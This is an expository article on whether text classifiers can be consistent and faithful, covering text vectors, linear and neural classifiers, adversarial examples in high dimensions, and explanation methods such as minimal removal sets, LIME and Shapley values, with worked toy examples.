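# Whether high-dimensional text classifiers can be logically consistent and faithful to their inputs

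## What a text classifier computes, and what is being asked of it

Text classification is the task of assigning a document to one of a fixed set of categories. Email programs separate spam from other messages, companies pick complaints out of their incoming mail, and advertising networks look for web pages with adult or violent content. Rules written by hand tend to break when the data change, so most classifiers learn from documents that people have labeled. In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their language processing textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) divide a learned classifier into four parts: a way to turn text into numbers, a function that computes a class from those numbers, a measure of error on the labeled documents, and a procedure that adjusts the function to reduce the error. After training, only the first two parts are used to classify documents.

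People can be dissatisfied with a classifier even when it is accurate. Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* describes classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. Before deploying a model, managers want to know how many harmless pages it might block. Staff who deal with customers have to explain why a particular page was classified as objectionable, and engineers need the exact reason for an error before they can fix it. A publisher with two nearly identical pages, only one of which carries advertising, complains instead that the decisions contradict each other.

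### From a document to a vector

A classifier does arithmetic, so the document must first be turned into a list of numbers, called its text vector. The oldest method is to count how many times each word in the vocabulary occurs in the document. This is called a bag of words because it ignores word order, so "late, not broken" and "broken, not late" get the same vector. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the example of *As You Like It*, which contains "battle" once, "good" 114 times, "fool" 36 times and "wit" 20 times. With a vocabulary of those four words, its vector is [1, 114, 36, 20]. Martens and Provost report that vectors for document classification usually have tens of thousands to millions of entries when phrases are included, nearly all of them zero for any one document.

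Raw counts give too much room to words that occur everywhere. The usual correction is tf-idf, which multiplies a word's frequency in the document (tf) by a measure of its rarity in the whole collection (idf):

tf(t, d) = 1 + log₁₀ count(t, d) if word t occurs in document d, otherwise 0

idf(t) = log₁₀ (N / df(t))

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × idf(t)

N is the number of documents in the collection, and df(t) is the number that contain the word. "Good" occurs in all 37 of Shakespeare's plays, so its idf is log₁₀(37/37) = 0, and its tf-idf in *As You Like It* is 0 even though it appears there 114 times. "Fool" occurs 58 times in *Twelfth Night*, but 36 of the plays contain it, so its tf-idf there is only about 0.03. "Battle" occurs just 13 times in *Henry V*, but only 21 plays contain it, so its tf-idf there is about 0.52. A word's tf-idf therefore depends partly on all the other documents in the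 collection, which matters to anyone who later wants to explain a decision.

Count vectors also fail to capture similarity between synonyms. "Car" and "automobile" have separate positions, and nothing a classifier learns about one carries over to the other. Dense embeddings address this by giving each word a short vector learned from the words that appear near it, so that words with similar neighbors get similar vectors. A document's vector can then be the average of its words' vectors. *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the typical length as 50 to 1,000 numbers, compared with 10,000 to 50,000 for a count vector, and notes that the individual dimensions have no clear interpretation. In a count vector, each position corresponds to a specific word, such as "refund."

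Language models compute a separate vector for a word in each context, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" and beside "account." BERT, an early and widely used language model, passes the text through 12 layers. It puts a special marker in front of every input, and the final layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for that marker. This vector, called the marker's last hidden state, represents the whole text. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a small classifier takes it as input. A common alternative is to average the final vectors of all the words.

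More sophisticated vectors do not always make a classifier more accurate. *The Influence of Feature Representation of Text* (Martinčić-Ipšić, Miličić and Todorovski, 2018) compared text representations on several tasks. Tf-idf was the most accurate on Reuters news stories in eight classes, with 91.2% against 88.9% for embeddings of 75 numbers. On university web pages, the embeddings were more accurate than tf-idf, 72.7% to 70.9%. The comparison predates classifiers built on BERT, but it shows that on some tasks a classifier can use a vector with readable dimensions without losing accuracy.

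### From the vector to a label

The simplest classifying function multiplies each number xⱼ in the text vector by a learned weight wⱼ, sums the products and adds a constant b, the bias:

score = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ

The score can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1, so that it can serve as a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, so answering "yes" when the probability is above 0.5 is the same as answering "yes" when the score is above 0. In this model, called logistic regression, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting score.

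A toy classifier that detects complaints has a bias of −1.0, weights for five words, and a weight of zero for all other words. Each xⱼ is 1 if word j occurs in the message and 0 otherwise. A customer writes, "The kettle came late and broken. I want a refund, thanks."

| Word | Weight | In the message | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (bias) | | | −1.0 |
| refund | +2.0 | yes | +2.0 |
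| broken | +1.2 | yes | +1.2 |
| late | +0.8 | yes | +0.8 |
| thanks | −0.5 | yes | −0.5 |
| great | −3.0 | no | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **2.5** |

The sigmoid turns 2.5 into a probability of 0.924, so the model classifies the message as a complaint. The largest weight in the model belongs to "great," which affected this decision only by being absent from the message, so a list of the model's weights is not an explanation of a single decision.

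In a linear classifier, "great" lowers the score by 3.0 wherever it appears. "Great, broken again" scores −1.0 + 1.2 − 3.0 = −2.8, so the sarcastic complaint is misclassified as coming from a happy customer. A designer could fix this by adding a feature that equals 1 only when "great" and "broken" occur together, with a weight of, say, +4.0. Jurafsky and Martin call such combinations feature interactions, and their standard example is negation ("don't love"). The problem is that a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs, even before counting triples or word order.

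Nonlinear classifiers learn the useful combinations from data. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a series of logistic regressions stacked on top of each other, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. The effect of "great" on the result can then depend on every other word in the message, so no single number records that effect. With BERT, the last step may still be a linear score, but the xⱼ in it are 768 unnamed quantities that already reflect interactions between words. Many people now skip the separate classifier and prompt a large language model for a label. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a model used this way may not be able to explain the label it gives.

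### Black boxes with every weight on view

A model may be called a black box because a company keeps it secret, which publishing it would fix. The harder problem is that nobody can follow the calculation of some models even when anyone can download their weights. BERT, for example, has about 100 million weights. A person doing one multiplication a second would need years to process a single message, and would still not know why the resulting probability was 0.924 rather than 0.3.

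Martens and Provost use a distinction from older research on expert systems, between tracing the steps of a decision and justifying it. They observe that the trace of a statistical model is often just a mathematical function applied to the data to produce a score. The toy classifier's trace also works as a justification because it consists of a few additions, each concerning a word the reader knows. A sum of fifty thousand terms would still be a complete and correct trace, but it would no longer be useful. In their judgment, this makes even linear models very hard to understand, and it is "essentially impossible" to understand how a large collection of decision trees classifies documents.

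So the black-box problem is a shortage of usable descriptions of the calculation. Any description short enough to use will leave something out, and we can't tell just from having the weights whether it leaves out something important.

### Three separate demands

People who ask for trustworthy classifiers usually want three things. The first is logical consistency, which means that decisions on related inputs or labels do not contradict a stated rule. For example, two messages with the same meaning should get the same label, and any message labeled a refund request should also count as a request. The second is relevance, which means that the decision is based on the parts of the text that bear on the question. The third is explanations that accurately report what the decision was based on. Small cases show that a good classifier does not necessarily provide all three.

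If every weight in the toy classifier is zero and the bias is +1.0, the classifier labels every message a complaint, with a probability of 0.731. Messages with the same meaning therefore always get the same label, as the rule requires. An explanation that attributes the label to the bias is also true. But the label has no relevance to the message, since a blank page would get the same one.

With the original weights, "I want a refund" scores 1.0 and counts as a complaint. "I want my money back" contains none of the five words, so it scores −1.0 and does not count as one. The first decision correctly depends on the word "refund", but the two decisions together break the rule that messages with the same meaning get the same label.

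Now suppose that the message about the kettle reaches the service desk with a note that reads "Complaint, because the goods came late." The label is right, and the classifier reached it mainly through relevant words. But the note misreports the decision, because "late" alone would leave the score at −0.2, below the threshold, while "refund" alone would clear it. The law sometimes requires such a note. American lenders, for example, must state the principal reasons for turning down an applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that both the regulation and its purpose require those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

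A truthful explanation can also reveal a bad decision. Jurafsky and Martin apply a six-feature sentiment classifier, with weights they made up for teaching, to a film review and get a score of 0.83, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. One feature is the logarithm of the review's length, which contributes 0.7 × 4.19, or about 2.9, to the score. Without it the score would be −2.1 and the label would be negative. A truthful explanation of this decision therefore has to mention that the review was 66 words and punctuation marks long, even though length doesn't express an opinion about the film. Shanklin and colleagues make the general point that a developer who wants to remove a model's reliance on a spurious feature needs an explanation that exposes the reliance, and that an unfaithful explanation leads the developer to fix the wrong thing.

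Relevance is also hard to judge because it depends on facts outside the model. In Martens and Provost's web-page study, the word "welcome" was among the reasons for labeling a page as adult content. Many adult sites open with a greeting and a request to confirm the visitor's age, so the word is relevant even though it looks like a mistake. Martens and Provost therefore separate explaining how the model works from explaining how the world works. An explanation of the model can be entirely correct and still leave open why the world is that way.

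### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

The note about late delivery is dangerous mostly because it sounds right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model arrived at its output. One common technique trains a second program to imitate explanations that people wrote. Its explanations tend to be plausible because the training rewarded imitation, but nothing ensures that they reflect the classifier's calculation.

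Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that highlights random content words in the input when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but every highlight would be false as a claim about what the classifier relied on. The system would still score well in an experiment that measured only how well users did. Jacovi and Goldberg then consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there, worse than an obviously bad one.

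They conclude that human judgment should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with the words that annotators marked as important does not help either, because when the classifier errs, a faithful explanation should report the mistaken grounds. The argument does not apply to the toy classifier, where anyone can check the note about lateness by hand. It does apply to every model too large to follow, and those are the models people want explained.

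The definition leaves open whether a faithful explanation must describe how a model computes its output or only how that output varies with the input. A program could store the toy classifier's output for each of the 32 possible combinations of its five words and look up the answer without adding anything. "Refund added 2.0 to the score" would be a fair summary of how this program's output varies but a false account of how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues define it by the model's behavior on a particular input, so the explanation meets only the second definition. Shanklin and colleagues note that Jacovi and Goldberg later called the requirement "vague and incomplete."

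Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness instead of treating it as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so for any method a critic can always find inputs where the explanation differs from the model's calculation. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn." A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one region of inputs but not a neighboring one.

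## Why many dimensions make a decision hard to read

Anyone can check the toy complaint classifier by hand, because only five words have nonzero weights. Martens and Provost studied a classifier that also used a weighted sum of words, but with a vocabulary of 73,730. Their data were 25,706 web pages, half of which had adult content. They used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which computes a score much as logistic regression does but chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes. It correctly classified 96.2% of the pages held back from training.

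### Two summaries that fell short

Martens and Provost first tried to imitate the SVM with a decision tree, a branching series of questions about single words. They trained the tree on the SVM's labels rather than the true ones. The tree had 327 nodes, which made it hard to read, and it agreed with the SVM on only 87% of pages. It disagreed with the SVM about three times as often as the SVM misclassified a page. Pruning the tree lowered the agreement further.

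Martens and Provost then listed the words with the largest weights. The top ten include "welcome," "enter," "adult" and "age," but "porn" appears only after more than 700 words, and "xxx" only after more than 10,000. To test how much such a list explains, they took 100 pages that the SVM had labeled adult. They counted a page as explained if the list contained a set of words whose removal would change the page's label. The list needed more than 2,000 words, about 3% of the vocabulary, to explain half the pages.

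More than half the pages had an explanation of fewer than two dozen words, but the words changed from page to page. The explanations for the 100 pages, at most ten per page, used 810 different words, and those for one Spanish page were entirely in Spanish. The explanations therefore have too little in common to combine into a short description of the model.

### Sparse documents and repeated evidence

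Text in general has this property, as Joachims (2001) argued in *A Statistical Learning Model of Text Classification for Support Vector Machines*. Because nearly all the entries in a count vector are zero, two documents on the same topic may share few words. Joachims prints four Reuters news stories about corporate acquisitions in which only ten words, all function words such as "the" and "of," occur in more than one story. Each story contains clear signs of its topic, but the words that indicate it differ from story to story.

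Much of the evidence about a text's topic comes from rare words. Joachims counted the cues in medical abstracts about pathology and found that an average abstract contains nine occurrences of words that point toward the topic, five of them from a pool of 4,080 rare words. A reader who memorized only the roughly 100 more common cues would miss more than half of the evidence in a typical abstract.

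The evidence is also redundant. For the acquisitions category, Joachims ranked the words by how much information each gives about the label, then trained a simple classifier on one slice of the ranking at a time. He scored each classifier at the setting where precision (the share of flagged stories that belong) equals recall (the share of belonging stories that get flagged). The classifier trained on the 200 best words scored 89.6. The one trained on the worst words, ranked 4,001 to 9,947, still scored 47.5, compared with 21.8 for random guessing. Hardly any word is useless, so the list has no natural cutoff.

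Redundant words also make a decision hard to read, because weight can be shifted between words that occur together without changing the score. In the toy classifier, "refund" has a weight of +2.0 and "want" has a weight of 0. Suppose that every training message with one of these words also has the other. Then weights of +1.0 for each would give every training message the same score, and so would −1.0 for "refund" and +3.0 for "want." The message about the kettle scores 2.5 under all three versions, but "refund" is the main reason in the first, has the same weight as "want" in the second, and counts as evidence against a complaint in the third. All three versions are equally accurate on messages that contain both words or neither. Their scores differ only on messages that contain just one of the words, such as "Refund, please," which scores 1.0, 0 and −2.0.

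Most training methods penalize large weights and would therefore choose the even split. Ten words that always occurred together would then get +0.2 each, and all ten would rank lower. This may partly explain why "porn" ranks so low in the web-page model, since pages that contain it tend to contain many other informative words.

Neural classifiers show something similar. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers on top of BERT and three related models. The classifiers in each pair differed only in the random starting weights of the added layers, and they gave the same label to the vast majority of texts. For those texts, Zafar and colleagues used four attribution methods, which score each word's importance, and compared the top-scoring quarter of words from each classifier. The overlap (words on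 both lists divided by words on either) averaged between 56% and 68%, depending on the method, compared with about 14% for two random lists. But for three of the four methods, the overlap was about as high with a copy whose added layers had never been trained, so much of the agreement does not come from what those layers learned.

Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy in the text is one cause, and a later experiment is consistent with this. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 copies of a classifier per task with different random seeds, and kept copies that were equally accurate. When the classes differed by a single word, "John" or "James," the copies gave almost identical attributions. When a random word replaced "James," so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the typical correlation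 between the copies' attributions for that class fell to around 0.7. On real texts, attributions were steadier for abstracts in astrophysics and number theory than for French press articles sorted into news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues explain this by the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary, though the two sets also differ in length and language. They used only one attribution method, so their results cannot separate variation due to the classifiers from variation due to the method.

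### Dense vectors and documents that collide

Dense embeddings lack even the readable coordinates of a count vector, each of which counts a particular term. In a linear classifier that uses averaged word vectors, rotating the word vectors and the weights together can change every coordinate without changing any score, so no single coordinate has a meaning that the decisions depend on.

Inside a network, a coordinate may also help represent many features at once. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) cites Llama 3 8B, a language model that uses vectors of 4,096 numbers to choose among more than 128,000 word pieces. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. This works because most features are absent from any one text, so the overlaps usually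 cause little interference.

For one kind of classifier, the unreadable coordinates turn out to be harmless. fastText is a fast and widely used program that averages the word vectors x₁, …, x_N of a document and multiplies the average by a matrix B to get one score per class. Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, point out that the multiplication can come first:

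B · (1/N) Σ xᵢ = (1/N) Σ (B · xᵢ)

Each word then has one number per class, and the calculation no longer needs the embedding. With two classes, only the difference between a word's two numbers matters, so each word has a single weight, as in the toy classifier. This exact translation back into words no longer works if there is a nonlinear layer between the average and the score.

Zolotov and Kung prove that averaging can also give different documents the same class for purely arithmetical reasons, an effect that no such translation removes. Suppose that word vectors have two coordinates, with "refund" at (1, 2), "thanks" at (1, −1) and "kettle" at (2, 1). The vectors for "refund" and "thanks" add up to the vector for "kettle," so the messages "Refund, thanks" and "Kettle" have the same sum even though they share no words. Their averages differ only by a factor of two, because one message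 is twice as long, and halving all the class scores does not change which is largest. The two messages therefore get the same class whatever B is.

If there are more words than coordinates, the word vectors are linearly dependent, so some combination a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … equals zero with at least one nonzero coefficient. If the coefficients are rational, multiplying them by a common denominator turns them into integers. When the negative terms are moved to the other side of the equation, each side describes a document containing |aᵢ| copies of each word i on that side, and the two documents have the same sum. If there are no negative terms, the combination is itself a document whose vectors sum to zero, and appending it to another document doesn't change that document's sum.

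The proof has four conditions: more words than coordinates, rational coefficients, averaging that ignores word order, and no bias term. Every practical vocabulary meets the first, and computers store only rational numbers. A small change to the argument removes the need for the last condition. If every word vector has an extra coordinate equal to 1, the same reasoning yields two documents of equal length with exactly the same average, provided the vocabulary has at least two more words than the original vectors have coordinates. Any classifier that uses only the average, linear or not, must then give both documents the same label.

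Collisions do harm only when the documents should get different labels, and the proof doesn't guarantee that colliding documents resemble natural text. The whole numbers may be enormous, so a colliding document might repeat one word thousands of times. Still, if a rule requires different labels for two such documents, this kind of classifier cannot follow it, however long it trains.

By contrast, GPT-type language models, which read words in order and predict the next one, almost surely give two different inputs different vectors at the last position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this. For a fixed pair of inputs, the distance between the two vectors depends smoothly on the model's weights (technically, it is analytic), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. At least one choice of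 weights separates the inputs, which rules out the first case. Random initialization then avoids the exceptional set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it. A search through about 5 billion pairs of inputs found none that shared a vector.

The proof fails if, for instance, two words have exactly the same embedding, and it does not cover BERT's marker vector or averages of final vectors. It also does not make a classifier's decisions easier to read. The vector contains the whole text in principle, but a classifier may use almost none of it, and the vector does not show which part the classifier uses.

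### Directions in which no document varies

Many dimensions cause a different problem for explanations based on gradients. A classifier's gradient at a document lists, for each input number, the rate at which the output changes as that number changes. A common explanation ranks words by the length of their part of the gradient. Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, argue that this ranking can consist largely of noise.

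The main example is a classifier of film reviews from IMDB. It takes 500 words per review and 64 numbers per word, which makes 32,000 inputs. About 4,000 directions in this input space account for 95% of the variation among the reviews, and 6,000 account for practically all of it. The reviews hardly vary in the other 26,000 directions, partly because short reviews are padded to 500 words.

The theory comes from Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They study a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

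N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

Only the weights wᵢ are trained, and all the data lie exactly in a flat subspace of the d-dimensional input space, which leaves ℓ directions unused. Each training step changes wᵢ by a combination of training documents, which have no component in the unused directions, so the part of wᵢ in those directions keeps its random starting value. That part has no effect on the score of any real document, because it is always multiplied by zero. But it does affect the gradient of the score with respect to the input, which includes slopes in the unused directions.

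This random part of the gradient is large. If k neurons are active for a document, the random part has length at least √(kℓ/2md), with a probability that approaches 1 as ℓ grows. With the dimensions of the IMDB data and half the neurons active, this bound is about 0.45. Melamed and Caruana expect slopes between real documents to be on the order of 1/√d, or about 0.006 here. A ranking by gradient length would then mostly reflect the network's random initial weights.

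Melamed and Caruana also prove a theorem about two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. In the same simplified setting, if the unused directions are a fixed share of all directions and the active neurons a fixed share of all neurons, the two networks' gradients are almost perpendicular in the unused directions. The cosine similarity of these parts of the gradients (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) is on the order of 1/√ℓ, again about 0.006 for IMDB. Two networks can therefore classify every real document the same way while their gradients have almost nothing in common in the directions the data doesn't use.

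The method turns this disagreement into a filter:

1. Train several more networks on the same data with new starting weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the original classifier and of each new network at the document, and split it into one vector per word.
3. Discard the words whose vector in the original classifier is longer than a threshold, since a large gradient is probably an off-data one.
4. For each remaining word, average the absolute cosine similarity between the original classifier's vector and those of the new networks, and return the words with the highest averages.

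The theorem does not cover the classifier the method is applied to, which is an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. Real reviews also lie only roughly in a flat subspace. The per-word comparison is noisier than the theorem implies, because random vectors of 64 numbers have an average absolute cosine of about 0.1. The method also takes absolute values, so two gradients that point in exactly opposite directions count as perfect agreement.

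As evidence, Melamed and Caruana show one film review and one script. In the review, which pans a Steven Seagal film, ranking by gradient length picks out neutral words, while their method highlights phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot." The script is malware written in PowerShell, a language for administering computers, and their method highlights the commands that download and run hidden code. Melamed and Caruana call the results outstanding, but they report no count over many documents and do not delete the highlighted words to see whether the score falls.

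The examples show that the highlighted words are plausible, not that they are faithful to the classifier's computation. There is reason to expect the two to differ, because the filter keeps words on which separately trained networks agree, and so favors what all the networks learn from the task. If the classifier in use relies on a quirk that the other networks lack, the filter will tend to hide the very thing an engineer needs to find. The theory provides good reason to distrust a raw gradient ranking, but much weaker reason to trust the words that remain after filtering.

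### Dimension and adversarial examples

The same unused directions help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed enough to switch the classifier's label but too slightly to change the label a person would give. Melamed and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a small step in the unused directions flips the classifier's label, and that the same direction works for every document. The proof requires far more unused directions than neurons. With IMDB's dimensions, it would cover only networks of fewer than 50 neurons, a limit they attribute to their proof technique. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty that shrinks all weights during training, reduce the effect. Melamed and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to data on curved surfaces.

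Superposition could also cause this weakness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features that together imitate a feature the input lacks. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that vulnerability in toy models more than triples as superposition forms, but the evidence it describes from deep networks is correlational. The earlier explanation depends on the input having too many dimensions for the data, and this one on the network having too few internal dimensions for its features, so both could apply to the same network.

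Recent work on image classifiers provides some support for a link between dimension and vulnerability to attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class. The estimate is lower for networks that resist attacks better, but even for the most resistant it is about 250 on one measure, compared with about 10 for natural images.

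Text is a harder case to attack, because nobody can move a document a short way in an arbitrary direction. An attacker has to swap words, and every swap produces the vector of some actual text. Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, did this to LSTM classifiers with embeddings of different sizes, replacing important words with near-synonyms until the label changed. Some of their accuracies, in percent, are these:

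| Embedding size | IMDB, original | IMDB, attacked | Twitter, original | Twitter, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 26 | 78.6 | 56.4 |
| 200 | 93 | 33 | 79.4 | 58.6 |
| 500 | 91 | 27 | 80.8 | 63.0 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 22 | 81.8 | 66.0 |
| 1,100 | 93 | 28 | 79.8 | 65.4 |

Larger embeddings did not make the classifiers clearly easier to fool. IMDB showed no trend, and on Twitter the classifiers with larger embeddings were somewhat harder to fool. This does not contradict the theory, because the theory concerns the share of directions that the data leave unused, and embedding size alone does not determine that share.

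The attacks also transferred poorly between classifiers of different sizes. On IMDB, classifiers were still 68% to 86% accurate on reviews altered to fool a classifier of another size. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that an attack is tuned to the embedding dimension, and propose combining the predictions of classifiers of several sizes by vote. But they also trained each classifier separately. If separately trained networks differ in the way Melamed and Caruana describe, attacks might transfer just as poorly between two classifiers of the same size, a case the experiment did not include.

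## Explaining one decision by its words

A few words may be enough to explain why a classifier with a large vocabulary labeled one document as it did, even though no short list of words describes the whole classifier. Methods for finding those words differ mainly in what they compare the document with. Some use the same document with a few words deleted, and others use an empty document, an average document or a slightly altered vector.

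### Words whose removal changes the label

Martens and Provost explain a decision with a minimal removal set, which is a set of words whose removal changes the predicted class, while removing only some of them does not. In symbols, a set E explains why classifier C gave document D its label if

C(D without E) ≠ C(D), and C(D without E′) = C(D) for every smaller set E′ inside E.

The message about the kettle scored 2.5 on the toy classifier. Without "refund" it scores 0.5, without "broken" 1.3 and without "late" 1.7, so no single removal changes the label. Removing "refund" and "broken" gives −0.7, and removing "refund" and "late" gives −0.3. Both removals change the label, so each pair is a minimal removal set. Removing "broken" and "late" gives 0.5, which leaves the label unchanged, so that pair is not a removal set.

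Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since a document with 100 different words has more than 75 million sets of five. Martens and Provost use a best-first search called SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification):

1. Delete each word in turn and run the classifier. Any word that changes the label by itself is an explanation.
2. From the sets that have not changed the label, take the one that moved the score furthest toward the other class.
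3. Add each remaining word to that set in turn and run the classifier again, skipping any set that contains an explanation already found.
4. Go back to step 2, up to 30 times by default.

The message about the kettle has 11 different words. The search first tests each word alone, which takes 11 runs, and "refund" lowers the score most. It then pairs "refund" with each of the other ten words and finds both explanations. This takes 21 runs in total, compared with 66 for trying every word and every pair.

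For a linear classifier with two classes, no explanation is smaller than the first one SEDC finds. Removing a word subtracts its contribution (its weight times its entry in the text vector) from the score, regardless of which other words are missing. SEDC therefore removes words in order of contribution, largest first, until the score reaches the threshold. Suppose this takes k words. A smaller set cannot subtract more than the top k − 1 words did, which was not enough to reach the threshold. The argument covers tf-idf vectors, because deleting a word sets its entry to zero, and logistic regression, because the sigmoid preserves the order of scores. It fails if deleting a word changes the other entries, which happens when a program rescales every vector to length 1.

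Nonlinear classifiers have no such guarantee. Martens and Provost checked for smaller sets by swapping several words in an explanation for fewer words from elsewhere in the document. The swaps shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, by one word, and took up to two hours per explanation.

On the web pages with adult content, SEDC could use up to 30 words per explanation. It explained 84% of cases for the linear SVM and 82% for a nonlinear one, and the smallest explanations averaged 15.1 and 11.1 words, respectively. Finding the first explanation took about 3 seconds for the linear model and 169 for the nonlinear one, mostly because the nonlinear model itself is slow. Some pages had no explanation because they contained too much evidence for removing 30 words to change the label. The search did better on the linear model's errors, which are what people mostly ask about. It explained 90.3%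 of the pages wrongly labeled adult, compared with 76.0% of those correctly labeled adult, and it needed fewer words.

The search also works on pages that the classifier failed to flag. For one such page, deleting "watch" and "bikini" changed the label to adult, which suggests that the training data had too few adult pages containing those words.

Anyone with access to the classifier can check a removal set by deleting the words and running the classifier again. But the set describes only one way to change the decision. SEDC found 25 explanations for the average page under the linear model, so someone must choose which one to show a user. If a classifier flags a page only when "adult" and "enter" both occur, each word is a complete explanation, and a user who sees one will not learn about the other.

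### A simple model fitted around one document

Attributions try to cover all the words by giving each an importance number. One way to get these numbers is to fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier near the document. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known version, LIME:

1. Make thousands of copies of the document and delete a random selection of words from each.
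2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Choose a small number of words, such as ten, and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which of those words are present. Errors on copies with more weight count for more.

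LIME explains a decision with coefficients that describe roughly how the predicted probability changes as words are removed from that document. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it can explain a classifier that uses dense vectors in terms of words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words LIME should find. On average, it found more than 90% of them. A greedy search similar to SEDC did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect on the prediction, which left the search no basis for choosing a word. The test checked only which words LIME listed, not whether their coefficients were right.

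LIME has helped find bad classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained an SVM to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME's explanations featured words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host." "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new collection of religious and atheist websites, the SVM was only 57.3% accurate. A version trained without many of these accidental clues was 69.0% accurate on the websites, although it did worse than the original on the held-out posts.

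The result depends on σ and on the random copies. If the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to the document, no linear model will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a program can measure the fit on the copies and show it to the user.

### Dividing the score among the words

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. For a document, start with no words, add them one at a time, and credit each word with the change in the score when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

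φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i, n is the number of words, and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are known.

The version of the toy classifier with an extra feature, worth +4.0 when "great" and "broken" appear together, gives "Great, broken again" a score of −1.0 − 3.0 + 1.2 + 4.0 = 1.2 and a blank page a score of −1.0. Adding "great" before "broken" lowers the score by 3.0, while adding it after "broken" raises the score by 1.0. The Shapley value of "great" is the average of these changes, −1.0. "Broken" raises the score by 1.2 if added first and by 5.2 if added second, so its Shapley value is 3.2. The two values add up to 2.2, the difference between the scores of the message and the blank page.

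Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a reason to prefer this division. They prove that it is the only additive attribution with three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the values and a starting value add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** an input that the explanation treats as missing gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a word's contribution grows or stays the same whatever other words are present, its value does not fall.

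The theorem takes v as given, but someone has to define the classifier's score when only some of the words are known. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, averages over possible values of the unknown words. For a linear model with independent words, the value of word j is its weight times (xⱼ − the average of xⱼ). If "refund" occurs in 30% of messages, it gets 2.0 × 0.7 = 1.4 in the message about the kettle, instead of 2.0. If "great" occurs in 20% of messages, it gets −3.0 × (0 − 0.2) = +0.6, because its absence now counts as evidence of a complaint.

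Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare three ways of filling in the unknown words. Baseline SHAP takes them from a fixed reference, such as a blank page. Interventional SHAP draws them at random from typical documents, ignoring the known words. Conditional SHAP averages over documents that agree with the known words.

The choice between interventional and conditional SHAP can determine whether a word gets any credit for a decision. Suppose that half of all messages contain both "refund" and "want," and the other half contain neither. The toy classifier gives "refund" a weight of 2.0 and "want" a weight of 0. For a message with both words, interventional SHAP assigns 1.0 to "refund" and 0 to "want." Conditional SHAP assigns 0.5 to each, even though the classifier ignores "want," because knowing that "want" is present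 reveals that "refund" is too.

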